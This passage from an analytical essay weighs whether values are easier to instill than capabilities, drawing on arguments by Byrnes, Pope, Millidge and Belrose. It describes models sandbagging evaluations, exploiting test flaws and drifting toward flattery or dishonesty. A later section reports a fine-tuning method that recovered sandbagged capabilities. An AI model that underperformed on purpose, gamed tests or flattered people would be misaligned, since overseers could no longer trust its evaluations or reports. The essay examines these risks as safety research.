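Format can also affect behavior. Writing down who might be hurt could help a model apply a moral judgment it would otherwise skip, much as writing out its steps helps it use algebra it already knows. That may be why written reasoning made STAR-1's refusals more effective for reasoning models but not for ordinary ones.

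### Correcting flawed skills and flawed values

All these replies compare amounts of training. Some pessimists think this misses the important asymmetry, which favours capabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an early version of this argument in 2022, which Byrnes quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025): "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." He thought nothing comparable happens when an aim is wrong but fitted the training examples.

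Suppose an AI agent runs a warehouse and believes that deliveries take two days when they really take four. The shelves run empty, and because the agent wants them full, it looks for the cause and corrects its estimate, even if nobody who trained it foresaw the mistake. Now suppose that training also left it with the slightly wrong aim of pleasing customers instead of serving them well. That error doesn't empty the shelves, so it doesn't prompt the agent to look for a mistake. If the agent does examine its own aims, it can judge them only by what it already wants. It might decide to stop flattering people, but it might as easily decide to stop being honest when honesty annoys them.

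Pessimists add that almost any training makes a model more capable, including training that has gone wrong. A model that exploits a flaw in a programming test still learns something about programming. But useful signals about human values come only from people who set out to provide them, and errors in those signals teach the wrong values. If raters prefer agreeable answers to honest ones, training rewards agreeableness. A model with exactly the intended values might even score lower than one with slightly different values, because it wouldn't take every chance to please the rater.

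On this view, the number of examples was never the main obstacle to alignment. A hundred thousand examples from a rater who likes flattery would teach flattery more reliably than a thousand would. The small size of LIMA's and s1's datasets would then be nearly irrelevant to how difficult alignment is. A small dataset does have the advantage that people can read all of it and remove examples that reward the wrong thing, though they will miss any errors they don't recognize.

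Answers in mathematics are also much easier to check. Software such as Lean can verify a formal proof line by line. Byrnes calls this a source of perfect external judgment and observes that moral philosophy has nothing like it. But macroeconomics, military strategy, law and running a business, which are on the same list, also lack such a check, and they are powerful capabilities. So the divide between fields with and without an automatic check doesn't match the divide between capabilities and values.

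Even if skills and values are equally easy to instill, they differ in the feedback they get. A badly run company eventually loses money, so events give some correction even to a skill that software can't check, though that correction is slow and easy to misread. A system whose aim differs from what its trainers intended may never produce a result that counts as a failure by that aim. The asymmetry is therefore clearest in mathematics and programming, where software can check the work, and weaker for skills such as strategy.

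#### Counter-arguments from Pope, Millidge and Belrose

Byrnes summarizes the opposing case, made by Millidge and Pope. Millidge argues that judging is easier than acting, and Byrnes illustrates this by noting that he doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. On this view, an AI that can take on human preferences at all can take on preferences about things nobody yet knows how to do, so its values could guide it in situations far beyond its present abilities.

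This is a good answer to the claim that values can't generalize as widely as skills, but not to the worry that the preferences are slightly wrong from the start, because a flawed preference would generalize just as widely as a sound one.

Pope also argues that a system can teach itself only if it is better at judging its own outputs than at producing them, because it has to pick out the good ones to learn from. If that is right, good judgment has to come before ability in any field where an AI improves by itself. Byrnes thinks this is sound but incomplete, because judgment can itself improve without any outside check. Mathematicians developed their subject for centuries without proof software, relying on a sense of which ideas were plausible and fitted together. An AI with that sense could extend its abilities in every field without human help, and nothing in the process would keep its aims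 in line with people's.

Belrose addressed a narrower version of the question in her reply to Byrnes's post on "AI is easy to control". Byrnes had objected that a system that keeps learning while in use may change after its developers have tested it. She granted that such learning is less stable, but said that the instability harms capabilities as well as alignment. Anyone who worries about it therefore needs a specific argument that it harms alignment much more, in ways that developers wouldn't notice. The warehouse example suggests one such argument, which is that continued learning might damage both the agent's estimates and its aims, but the agent has a reason to repair the estimates.

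#### How much depends on the AI's independence

Byrnes traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. As long as people take part in each step, they can give feedback on each new option, and the optimists' argument applies. He expects that to change once AI systems can make and build on their own discoveries without people, and he is mostly pessimistic.

To illustrate, Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev who gave early humans drives such as hunger and a dislike of pain so that they would pass on their genes. Her design worked when she tested it in Africa 100,000 years ago. When she returns today, she finds people taking drugs to suppress their hunger and exploring imaginary worlds on screens. Ev had some inkling that people might alter her design, because some drugs and methods of contraception already existed during her test. But Byrnes thinks the details would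 surprise her, and that she probably didn't foresee inventions such as ice cream and video games.

Katja Grace and Jacob Cannell dispute the analogy, arguing, in Byrnes's summary, that Ev ought to be fairly satisfied, since humans haven't died out and most still want children. A commenter under the review points out that millions of personal anecdotes, court judgments and books of philosophy give language models a far more detailed account of what people want than a few drives could. Another commenter argues that goals expressed as concepts carry over to new situations better than goals tied to sensations, such as a liking for sweetness. Byrnes replies to the first commenter that the transition he fears hasn't happened yet, so present models can't show how it would affect their values.

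He may be right, but his reply also means that the good behaviour of present models can't reassure him, much as Soares would not count good moral answers as evidence against his view. Researchers could test part of the disagreement now by introducing a small error into a model's skills and a small flaw into its aims, then letting it work and learn for a long time with little supervision. If the pessimists are right, the skill error should shrink but the flaw in its aims should not.

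OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits included willingness to accept correction among the rewarded behaviours. In one sample conversation, a user can't find a clinical trial that the model had supposedly cited on a turmeric compound as a treatment for Crohn's disease, and the rewarded answer retracts the claim. That error can be checked by finding out whether the trial exists. A model's aims have no such outside check, but a model that welcomed correction of its aims just as readily would partly make up for this, for as long as people kept correcting it. Its developers would have to instill that willingness, and get it nearly right, before it could help to repair anything else.

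### Dangerous skills that nobody has noticed

If a few hundred examples can bring out a skill, a test given before training on them is a poor guide to what the model could soon do. An evaluator who gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct the AIME in the ordinary way would have badly underestimated what it could do after training on 400 of LIMO's examples. An evaluator testing for a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer systems, could make the same mistake.

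Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, connect this risk to the breadth of pretraining, which produces general abilities that make a model useful for many purposes but also create more opportunities for misuse. They argue that developers should treat control over capabilities as a separate goal from alignment. Alignment often depends on context and people's preferences, whereas capability control sets hard limits on what a model may do, which must hold even when someone deliberately tries to get around them.

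One of the three groups of methods acts on the training data. This could be effective because the evidence on small datasets suggests that a few hundred examples are good at bringing out what a model has already learned but bad at teaching it a subject it never encountered. It should therefore be much harder to teach a dangerous task to a model whose pretraining left out the specialist material. But the knowledge such a task requires is often ordinary. Breaking into a computer system, for example, draws on the same understanding of programming that makes a model a good software assistant, so removing that knowledge would ruin the product.

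Some kinds of skill are probably easier to bring out than others. s1 and LIMO needed a stronger model to write their traces, and people who want to misuse a model may not have one with the skill they want. The sail-problem experiment needed no such model, only a problem with a reference answer. Skills that a program can check, such as getting past a computer's defences, may be easy to bring out in the same way. Tasks that require a long series of actions seem to need much more data, which gives some protection for now.

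A model might also hide a skill by deliberately performing below its ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports an experiment in which fine-tuning on weak demonstrations, followed by reinforcement learning with weak rewards, removed the sandbagging and recovered between 86% and 99% of the models' capabilities. The method didn't work on every kind of sandbagging model.

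Since a test takes only a few GPU-hours, evaluators could fine-tune a model on several small datasets before deciding that it lacks a dangerous skill, and report the datasets they used. Success would prove that the skill is within reach, but failure would prove much less, because a better set of examples, or a longer trace from a better teacher, might have worked. Evaluators also have to think of a skill before they can test for it.

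### Which versions of the asymmetry claim survive

The strongest version of the claim, that a model can learn values from less fine-tuning data than anything else, is false. LIMO's 800 traces were enough to refute it, and the single sail problem would also refute it, even after allowing for the part of the gain that came from fixing the base model's faulty answers. A defender could limit the claim to skills that weren't already latent in the model. But values might then need less data than the remaining skills only because pretraining had taught values and not those skills, which would make it a claim about what pretraining covers.

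LIMA no longer supports the claim that values are easier to instill than capabilities, but any support from elsewhere remains. Millidge's reasons for the claim concern the difference between judging and acting, and the reasoning experiments don't affect them. Their main weakness is still that a model can judge well and act otherwise. The self-correction argument makes Millidge's version of the claim harder to defend for systems that work alone for a long time, because a model's skills might keep improving while a flaw in its values remained.

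Pope's version, in which a model acquires values before the capabilities that could destroy a civilization, also survives, but latent skills make it harder to check. A model may be a few hundred examples away from a dangerous skill long before any test detects it. To know whether values came first, developers would have to compare when the model acquired them with when the skill came within reach, rather than when the model first displayed the skill.

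The parity objection doesn't affect the mildest version of the claim, that some feasible amount of training can instill values, because that version makes no comparison. OpenAI's trait experiment gives it some direct support, but not for the dangerously capable systems that Soares worries about.
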